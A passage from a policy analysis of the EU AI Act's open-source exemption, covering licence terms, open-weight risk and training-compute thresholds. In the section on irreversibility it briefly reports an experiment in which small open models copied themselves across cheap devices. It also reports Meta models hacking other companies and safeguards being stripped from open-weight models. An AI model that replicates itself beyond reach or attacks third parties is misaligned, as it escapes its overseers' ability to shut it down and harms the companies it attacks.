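In *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*, a letter dated 10 April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to confirm that models with such restrictions do not count as open source under the Act (Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues, 2025). They also complained that companies were withholding code and information about training data, which left small firms unable to assess privacy or copyright risks. They wanted the Commission to follow international work on a definition and consider issuing guidance.

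Some of the letter's claims were wrong or out of date. One was that Meta prohibited the use of Llama to train other AI systems. The Llama 2 licence did bar people from using the model or its output to improve other large language models. But five days before the letter, Meta had released Llama 4 under terms that allow such training, as long as anyone who distributes a resulting model gives it a name beginning with "Llama".

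The letter also complained that Meta forces anyone who builds a highly successful system on Llama to negotiate a special licence. But the Llama 4 licence counts users in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that becomes enormous afterwards does not need one. In practice, the requirement affects companies that were already among the largest in the world. The signatories were right that the licence discriminates between users, but they overstated how many it affects.

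### The Commission's answer

The Commission opened a consultation on its guidelines twelve days after the letter and published the result in July 2025. The guidelines do not adopt the Open Source AI Definition or require a licence from the Open Source Initiative's list. But they give four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
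- restrictions that apply above a certain number of users;
- requirements to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The European Commission also denies the relief to developers who charge for a model indirectly. This includes developers who let academics use a model for free but make businesses pay, and those who offer it only on a website where users must watch advertisements. Requiring personal data also counts as charging, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. A developer may still sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the open model remains fully usable without it.

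Some conditions are acceptable. The licence can require users to credit the developer, or to pass on modified versions under the same or comparable terms. The developer can verify users' identities for safety reasons if the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin.

The 31 politicians therefore got most of what they wanted on licence terms and very little on data. The Commission did not say whether their letter had influenced it.

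### Four licences put to the test

The results below concern only the licence, not the other conditions for relief.

| Licence | Deciding term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license" | Passes |
| Llama 4 Community License | "greater than 700 million monthly active users" | Fails |
| Gemma Terms of Use | "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage" | Very probably fails |
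| Moonshot AI's modified MIT licence | "prominently display" the model's name in very large products | Probably passes |

The Apache 2.0 licence clearly qualifies. It lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, including in closed products, if they keep the required notices and mark the files they have changed. The Commission expressly accepts conditions like these. Mistral Large 3 uses this licence, so it passes the licence part of the test even though Mistral has not released its training data, training code or a paper.

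The Llama 4 licence does not qualify for the relief, for more than one reason. The licence text on Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* page gives companies above the 700 million-user limit no rights unless Meta chooses to grant them. This matches the Commission's example of a user-number threshold almost exactly.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forms part of the licence, contains a more serious restriction for Europeans. Meta does not grant individuals or companies based in the EU the licence rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It describes the Llama 4 models as natively multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole released family. Europeans may use a finished product that contains Llama 4, but a software company in Berlin has no licence to build one. It would be very odd if Meta got relief meant to encourage European innovation for a model that European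 developers have no right to use.

Even if Meta deleted the 700 million clause, its download form might still rule out the relief. The form asks for a full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and Meta handles the answers under its general privacy policy. The Commission would treat the form as a kind of payment unless Meta used the answers only for security.

**The Gemma terms** contain none of the Commission's four examples, at least in the clauses on use. The problem is the control that Google keeps. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* require users to follow a separate list of prohibited uses, and Google reserves the right to restrict usage that it reasonably believes breaks the agreement. Google may update the list from time to time, according to its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

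The Commission expects a licence to guarantee that the developer will not use its intellectual property to restrict use. Google promises close to the opposite, although it is unclear how it could remotely disable a copy on someone else's computer. Google's best defence would be that its prohibitions are safety terms, which the Commission sometimes permits, but this defence is weak because Google can change the list of prohibitions after people have built products on the model. This conclusion applies only to models released under these terms, since Google can license later versions differently.

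**The modified MIT licence** is the most debatable of the four. The ordinary MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the work if they keep the copyright notice. The Chinese company Moonshot AI added one condition when it released its Kimi K2 model. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface.

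Moonshot AI's licence probably meets the Commission's guidelines, because it asks large companies only for credit, which the guidelines allow. A company that displays the name keeps all its rights without paying or asking permission. An official who read the guidelines' wording on scale more literally could still disqualify the licence, because the requirement depends on the number of users. But the Commission's example of a disqualifying term is a duty to obtain another licence. If Moonshot AI required a separate licence above the same thresholds, the model would clearly fail, even though the clause would affect exactly the same companies.

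The Act's relief for open-source models has two purposes. One is to let people build on models freely, and for that purpose it makes sense to reject Llama 4 and accept Mistral Large 3. The other is to avoid documenting what is already public, and for that the difference in licence hardly matters, because a downstream firm with any number of users can learn about as much from Llama 4's files and model card as from Mistral's.

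### Can an open-source licence forbid dangerous uses?

The European Commission's guidelines give two different answers on whether an open-source licence can restrict use. In paragraph 80, the Commission expects the licence to allow use without restrictions, except those that ensure credit and redistribution under the same or comparable terms. In paragraph 84, it lets developers include specific safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

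Read literally, paragraph 80 forbids what paragraph 84 allows. The most sensible reading treats paragraph 84 as a narrow exception to paragraph 80, because otherwise paragraph 84 would have no effect. But the Commission does not describe it as an exception and gives no example of an acceptable clause.

BloomZ was among the most open models in the 2024 study, but its weights carry a RAIL licence that forbids people to publish generated text without saying that a machine wrote it. A ban on using the model to build weapons would clearly satisfy paragraph 84. It is less clear whether the labelling rule does, because it could prevent deception in an election but applies equally to a harmless poem. If that one clause is disproportionate, the developer could lose relief despite having published far more than the Act requires.

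The same question applies to Meta's policy, which has a much longer list of bans. It bans use for terrorism and illegal weapons, but also for spam and operating heavy machinery. Some of these bans would probably pass a proportionality test, and others might not. The Commission has not explained whether one disproportionate clause disqualifies the whole licence.

Many open-source advocates would remove the exception. Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues described the exemption as one for systems that people can use "without restrictions on user or use case". In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed a March 2025 draft of the code of practice that exempted open-source developers from a duty to prohibit certain downstream uses. That duty would have forced them to choose between following the code and using a licence that the organisation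 considers open source.

The present wording gives cautious developers an incentive to leave out safety terms. A developer who uses plain Apache 2.0 can be confident that the licence qualifies, but one who forbids dangerous uses can't be sure the AI Office will find the wording proportionate. Such terms may not prevent much misuse, but the Commission probably did not intend to discourage them. It could solve most of the problem by stating that paragraph 84 takes priority and publishing a few template clauses.

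### Who checks a claim to relief?

Providers judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and one that decides it qualifies does not write the documents. The guidelines are meant to help providers make this decision.

Outsiders can easily read a model's licence, but it is hard for them to find out whether its provider relies on relief. The public cannot tell a provider that claims an exemption from one that has a complete but unpublished technical file. Meta's and Google's release terms do not show whether either company claims relief.

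Downstream firms are in a better position because they can ask the provider for the documentation they need. If it refuses because it considers itself exempt, they can read the licence and judge whether that is plausible. Article 89(2) also gives them the right to submit a reasoned complaint to the AI Office. However, Meta excludes EU companies from the Llama 4 licence, so many of the firms most likely to complain have no right to build on the model.

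If the AI Office rejected a provider's claim to relief, the provider would be in breach for failing to produce the documents or appoint a representative. The rules on relief do not punish a company for misusing "open source" in advertising, which would be a matter for other law, such as consumer protection. The Commission's first reported requests to providers concerned safety incidents, so a licence dispute over a less advanced model may not be an early priority.

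Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so under the Act's transition period it would have until August 2027 to make the model comply, even without relief. By then many developers may have moved on to newer models, possibly under different licences. In the meantime, the Commission could make claims to relief easier to check by asking each provider that relies on it to publish a short statement naming the model and its licence.

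## Why do safety advocates say a licence is a poor guide to risk?

The safety objection to a licence test starts from the fact that a licence does not change what a model can do. That depends on the model's weights, and on the software and computing power someone runs it with. The licence sets out what users may lawfully do. Apache 2.0 and the Llama 4 licence give people very different rights, but if a developer swaps one for the other, the weights stay the same, and a person who wants help with a cyberattack gets as much help as before.

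A developer could release a model under a research-only licence, which does not qualify for relief, and switch to Apache 2.0 the next day. The model would then qualify if it met the other conditions, but the change of licence would not affect how dangerous it is. A licence test can also rank two models the wrong way round, denying relief to a weak model whose licence bans commercial use and granting it to a much stronger one under Apache 2.0.

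A licence can still affect risk by changing how people behave. A company with lawyers will avoid a forbidden use, and a platform may delete a modified copy if the developer complains that it breaks the terms. But licence terms restrain only people who fear enforcement. Someone planning a poisoning already risks prison, so the threat of a lawsuit over a licence adds very little deterrence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, used similar reasoning in a July 2026 post on its website. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

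Supporters of the licence test can reply that it was meant to reward openness, and that the Act deals with danger separately, by classifying some models as posing systemic risk. This is a good defence of the current Act, because no licence exempts a provider from the safety duties.

The reply is weaker as a defence of a pure licence rule, which would have no systemic-risk condition. Even under the current Act, it depends on the right models being classified as posing systemic risk. Some supporters of open models also dislike this arrangement. An article defending open-source AI in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum accepts that classification thresholds are a good-faith effort to avoid overregulation, but still finds the approach troubling.

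### Do people keep to licence terms?

The best evidence on compliance is *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Queen's University in Canada that followed licences from models on Hugging Face into software on GitHub. The researchers took 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for Python programs that named them, and checked the code to confirm that each program loaded the model. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They then compared each model's licence with the repository's and counted a violation when the two were incompatible under their rules.

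By that measure, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a repository broke the model's terms. In most of the violations, the model had a licence written for machine learning, often with limits on use, and the repository that loaded it had a permissive licence such as MIT. Only 0.4% of the links from models with a machine-learning licence led to a repository with the same kind of licence.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on which rules are used to identify violations, however. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the rules behind the EU's own Licensing Assistant to the same stage, they found violations in 3.2% of links, and with rules from an earlier study they found 1.1%. They attribute the gap to the older rules ignoring the special terms of machine-learning licences. That is plausible, but many of these repositories probably contain no weights, only code that fetches the model from Hugging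 Face, so it is arguable whether their developers had to pass on the model's terms at all.

The study also did not check for misuse. A program with an MIT licence may obey every ban in the licence of the model it loads. The figures support the more modest claim that restrictions tend to be no longer visible after one step of reuse, so the next user may never see them or know to follow them.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD) and found that 95.8% did not include the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study. The sample covered only models with at least one "like", a listed training dataset and an application that used them, so the rates for all models on Hugging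 Face may differ.

Jewitt and colleagues argue that a licence label without the licence text leaves users unsure of their rights, and that ordinary copyright may then apply, under which only the author may use the work. This seems a little strict in practice, since a developer who labelled a model "Apache 2.0" would have trouble suing someone who relied on the label. But the main attraction of a licence test is that officials only have to read a document, and most of these models are released without that document.

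The argument also assumes that copyright covers a model's weights, which is open to doubt. EU copyright law protects an author's own intellectual creation, and weights are numbers that an automated training process produces. A developer could answer that people made creative choices about the data and the design, though it's hard to say how much of that creativity ends up in any particular number. If copyright does not apply, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it and may not include someone who got the weights from a third party. Restrictive terms like Meta's, and any ban on dangerous uses, would then bind fewer people than they appear to.

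### What a developer cannot take back

A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it, close the accounts of those who abuse it, improve its safeguards and withdraw it. It can't do any of this with a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. For this reason, Amodei thinks open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones. Tests by the *Financial Times* and the safety group Alice, reported in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), showed that people can remove the safeguards built into open-weight models.

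Some open models may have few safeguards to remove. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*, reports on the safety organisation SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Anthropic's Claude refused so consistently that the testers could not complete the benchmark. Refusal rates measure a model's safeguards, not how useful its answers would be to an attacker. The result still illustrates the problem with licences, because GLM-5.2's MIT licence clearly gives people all the rights that the EU's test requires.

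Constantin also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers got small models to copy themselves across cheap Android TV boxes. Every model they tested was open, so this is not a fair comparison with closed models, whose weights outsiders don't have and so can't copy. But it does point to a difference in how easily the two can be shut down. If a hosted model starts doing something dangerous, its developer knows where the weights are and can switch it off, while nobody has a list of all the computers that hold a copy of an open model.

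Permanence also benefits users, who can keep their copy whatever the developer does. In an essay summarised by Noqta (2026), the security researcher Niels Provos adds that users can record the model's reasoning for later audits, and that no government can order the developer to take the model away from them. He cites Anthropic's hosted model Fable 5, which users lost overnight, as a warning. A hospital that depends on a model may worry more about losing it than about what strangers do with other copies.

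Hosting does not guarantee safety either. A Meta model hacked another company only days before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay on AI in August 2026, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions at least three times that AI models from Meta and other developers hacked other companies. Later in the year, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their own safety incidents. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that laboratories often run models internally before adding safeguards.

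These incidents are good evidence that closed models aren't necessarily safe, but they are much weaker evidence against the irreversibility argument. If a closed model attacks someone, the company running it can stop it, even though it can't undo the damage. If an open-weight model did the same thing on a stranger's server, its developer might not even find out.

### A release decision in two periods

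People can agree that publishing weights is irreversible and still disagree about whether to do it. Suppose a developer must choose between publishing a model's weights and hosting the model over two periods. Open release is worth 10 units more than hosting in each period, because people can adapt the model and run it privately, so the total gain is 20. But with probability *p*, someone finds a way after the first period to do 500 units of harm with the model, which a host would have prevented by withdrawing it. The expected loss is 500 × *p*.

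**Open release is better if 20 > 500 × *p*, which means that *p* must be below 4%.**

| Chance of preventable harm (*p*) | Size of harm | Expected loss | Gain from openness | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 20 | Host |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 20 | Publish |
| 2% | 1,500 | 30 | 20 | Host |

Two people whose estimates of *p* differ by three percentage points can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack that precisely. Even people who accept the same probability will disagree about a release if they have different sizes of harm in mind, such as stolen credit cards and a pandemic.

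The availability of other models also matters, because *p* is the chance of harm that withdrawal would have prevented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker uses the model to cause the harm, but a 60% chance that the attacker would have had an equivalent model anyway. Withdrawal would then help in only 40% of those cases, so *p* falls from 5% to 2% and publishing becomes the better choice. How quickly open models catch up with closed ones can therefore determine whether to publish, even when everyone agrees about how dangerous the model is.

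The calculation can also include Provos's point about permanence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the host withdraws the model after the first period for an unrelated reason, and that users would then lose 40 units. This adds 8 units to the expected gain from open weights, raising it to 28, which is more than the expected loss of 25 at *p* = 5%.

The developer could also host the model first and publish the weights later. If one period of hosting revealed any danger before someone exploited it, the developer could publish only when there was none. At *p* = 5%, this would be worth 10 units with a probability of 95%, or 9.5 on average, compared with a net loss of 5 from publishing immediately. At *p* = 2%, it would be worth 9.8, almost as much as the 10 from publishing immediately. But it is optimistic to assume that hosting would reveal any danger, because people use a hosted model with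 its safeguards in place. An uneventful period therefore reveals less about what they could do with weights they had altered.

The licence mainly affects the gain in this calculation. Moving from a research-only licence to Apache 2.0 would let more people build on the model, which might raise the gain from 10 units to 15. It would hardly change the chance or size of an attack by someone who ignores licences. A licence is therefore reasonable evidence of how useful a release will be to law-abiding people, which is roughly what the lawmakers wanted to reward.

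### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

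Defenders do use open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in an analysis of Amodei's proposals, lists authorised security testing and work on sensitive data among the legitimate uses. The firm considers Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible, but adds that limiting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from obtaining advanced capabilities. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments that concentrate on keeping advanced models away from bad actors may neglect the repair of the vulnerable systems those actors would attack.

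The balance probably differs between fields. In computer security, the same model can help one person find a flaw and another person fix it, so the outcome depends largely on who acts first and how quickly organisations install the fix. In biology, by contrast, Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case.

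If he is right about biology, giving everyone the same model would not restore the balance between attackers and defenders, because the defenders' main problem is manufacturing and distribution, which a better model would not solve. But he worries about future models as much as present ones, and he does not claim to have shown that any released model gives attackers this advantage. He says rigorous testing before release should settle such questions.

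### Where companies and campaigners stand

Anthropic's representatives have not all made the same claim. Guillaume Princen, the company's head of international business, told Bloomberg TV on 14 October 2026 that "by definition, there's more risk" with open models. Amodei's position is narrower. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would use them to determine whether an open model poses more risk and whether its developer can reduce that risk. He also approves of recent industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

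Princen's claim is true only when comparing open and closed releases of the same model. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so opening it adds at least some risk. But open models as a group are not necessarily riskier than closed ones. A small open model that can barely write working code is much less dangerous than the most capable hosted systems.

Amodei's version fits well with the AI Act's safety duties, which also depend on capability rather than openness. The main difference is that he wants to use tests to judge how dangerous a model is, whereas the Act starts from a presumption based on training compute. He was writing mainly about American policy and did not propose changing the EU's documentation relief.

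Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Constantin notes that Europe, the Middle East and Africa are Anthropic's fastest-growing region, that the company is close to a stock-market listing, and that Princen spoke eight days after Mistral announced a large new open-weight model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a criticism from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, especially for a claim about all open models, but it doesn't refute the argument that nobody can recall published weights.

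OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July 2026 Axios described the company as sharing Anthropic's wariness of open models, but by 27 July Axios was listing it among the signatories of the letter defending them. This need not be a change of mind, because a company can consistently want more scrutiny of open models and oppose restrictions on them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety and lobbies on the AI Act, goes much further than Amodei. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling on governments to facilitate a pause in advanced AI development, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Such a pause would affect hosted models as much as open ones. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the institute asks for better protection of people who give information to the Commission.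 Neither statement is a position on who should get open-source relief. The three civil-society groups that want the EU to verify providers' compute figures are closer to the subject, but their complaint covers both open and closed models.

Meta argues for openness but keeps its best models closed. In his August essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters. Three days earlier, it had announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

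Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie, citing Bloomberg. He may well be sincere about security, but Meta also has an obvious commercial reason to keep its strongest product to itself, and it is unclear from his brief explanation how much each reason mattered.

Meta's safety reports support the view that how a model is released affects its risk. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own hosted assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several AI agents, attaches the same condition to its finding of moderate or lower risk. According to the *Muse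 Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), that model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied, though not for loss of control, and Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower afterwards.

Findings like these do not necessarily apply to published weights, because a user who runs the model independently can leave out any protection that Meta operates on its own servers. Meta says it has built strong safeguards into Muse Spark Open. To judge that release, the AI Office would need to know how the model behaves after someone has tried to remove those safeguards, and no licence would provide that information.

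## Does training compute mark the right limit for relief?

Training compute, unlike a licence, has some connection with what a model can do, since models trained with more compute are usually more capable. The AI Act relies on this when it ends open-source relief at 10^25 FLOP. But the connection is loose, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

### Two models and one formula

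A common rule of thumb needs only two numbers:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

Two of the best-known open-weight models released in 2024 fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December.

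| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compared with the threshold | Almost four times | About a third |

Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models gives the same compute figure. The Austrian regulator RTR does too, according to the German magazine article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

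DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the Llama model's training compute, yet it roughly matched or beat that model on several tests. DeepSeek reported 88.5% against Llama's 88.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and 90.2% against 73.8% on a set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but even if it substantially overstated its model's scores, the results would not imply a tenfold difference in ability.

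Much of the saving comes from the design. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks called experts, and a routing component picks eight of them for each token, alongside one that is always active. The model can store what it has learned in 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training compute reflects the number used per token, but the model's ability also depends on how much it can store.

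A developer who applies the official formula carelessly can overestimate the training compute of a model with this design. The formula in the European Commission's guidelines uses the total number of parameters and is offered only for some dense models. Applied to DeepSeek-V3, it would give 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too high and well above the threshold. For other designs, the developer has to count the operations the model actually performs.

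A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. The chips were Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta says they ran at 38% to 43% of that. This gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a little above the first estimate, perhaps because the hours include more than the main training run. Both estimates are far above the threshold.

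The choice of method matters more for models close to the threshold. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

### Why the negotiators chose 10^25

In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The Parliament wanted duties for all such models. The compromise in December put light duties on every general-purpose model and reserved heavy duties for a top tier, so the negotiators needed a way to decide which models belonged in that tier.

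Little more than a month after a US executive order introduced a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the EU settled on a tenth of that, 10^25. In questions and answers published the same month, the Commission explained that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models of the time. The threshold therefore marked out the leading models of 2023 and was not based on evidence that models become dangerous at that amount of compute.

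There are still good reasons to use compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is the most suitable single measure for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. It correlates with capability, developers can know it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it, since a large training run leaves traces such as cloud contracts and electricity bills. Testing for dangerous capabilities is possible only once a model exists, and experts may disagree about the results. The European Commission adds that compute conveniently combines model size and the amount of data in one number, though it concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy.

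A high threshold also spares most developers from having to prove anything. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. About twenty received questions about copyright and training data. These requests for information don't list every company above the threshold, but they suggest that the safety rules mainly affect a small group of companies.

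Heim and Koessler describe training compute as an initial filter that should lead to notification and closer examination. The results of that examination, rather than compute, should decide which precautions are appropriate. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, reads the Act similarly, arguing that systemic risk works more as a proxy for how little anyone knows about these models than as a concrete threshold for intervention.

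The safety duties fit that idea fairly well, because they begin with an evaluation. The loss of open-source relief fits it less well. A provider loses the relief because of the compute figure, before anyone has examined the model. A reassuring evaluation does not restore it unless the Commission also accepts that the model does not belong in the class.

According to *Recital 111*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Under the recital, they may also reflect how the provider places the model on the market and how many users it may affect. A threshold could therefore treat open and closed releases differently, although the present one does not.

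### How much can developers do with less compute?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds like the EU's are shortsighted and likely to fail. She considers the relationship between compute and risk too uncertain, and too quick to change, for a fixed threshold to work. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger open-weight model from 2023. By the rule of thumb, Falcon took about five times as much compute to train.

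This is good evidence that compute cannot rank models from different years. It is weaker evidence against using compute as a filter, since both models are far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the Act treats them the same. A model below the threshold with the abilities it was meant to catch would be a more serious problem, and DeepSeek-V3 comes much closer to that.

Better algorithms and data make such models more likely over time. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, matching a model trained at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 1/27 as much compute, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than four times the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

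The threefold figure is uncertain, however. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard sets of text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the two ends of that range imply very different reductions in the compute needed.

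| Halving time | Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^22 |

At the fast end of the range, the model's training compute would fall below even the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, while at the slow end it would still be about a sixth of the original.

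The gains may also depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Earlier estimates put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. They concluded that much of the difference came from changes that help most at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, small models have improved more slowly than the averages suggest, and a yearly rate taken from frontier models overstates what a laboratory can do on a small budget.

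Distillation uses a strong model to train a weaker one, for instance by having the strong model write examples for the weaker one to learn from. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the strong model's training compute does not count towards the weaker model's total. The compute used to generate the examples does count, even for examples the developer discards, unless the examples are publicly accessible.

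This count leaves out the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of the training data. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a dense model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A larger model wrote 2 trillion of those tokens. It uses 100 billion parameters per token and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating text takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold, even though the smaller model depends a good deal on one trained with five times the threshold.

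DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its reasoning model R1, to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a demanding American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model's compute total is a poorer guide to its ability when it leaves out the earlier models used to create it, though it would be unreasonable to expect the Commission to add up the compute for all of them, since the developer may not know the figures.

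The rule may help open science, since a laboratory must count the compute used to make synthetic data only if it keeps the data private. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, so the exemption is probably not meant to reward openness.

**Reinforcement learning** improves a model by having it attempt problems and strengthening the behaviour that succeeds. This can take relatively little compute. DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 with 147,000 chip-hours of extra training, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to train V3. The mathematics competition score rose from 39.2% for V3 to 79.8% for R1. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this method because a computer can check the answers, so the same amount of training may achieve less in other fields.

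The Commission counts compute used for reinforcement learning, although compute for the auxiliary models that score the attempts can be left out. If developers spend far more on this training than DeepSeek did on R1, the total will reflect it. But 5% more compute hardly changes a model's position relative to the threshold, even though it may change the model's abilities a great deal.

Training compute does not include the compute spent when people use a model. A user can let a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and pick the best answer. Snell and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that a small model given extra compute at use could beat a model 14 times larger, for the same total compute, on problems the small model could already sometimes solve. On the hardest problems, a larger model still did better. The provider of a hosted model can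 limit how long it runs, but once the weights are public, that limit depends on the user's budget.

This evidence supports Hooker's criticism of a fixed number, but it does not yet show that compute has stopped working as a filter. Developers who can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP can also use mixture-of-experts, distillation and reinforcement learning. The most capable models are therefore still likely to be above the threshold, which mostly misses models that approach or match the leading models of a year or two ago.

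### Which open models are above the threshold?

The strongest complaint from open-science developers is that the threshold could take away their relief and give a university or non-profit the same safety duties as a company. This is mainly a concern about the future.

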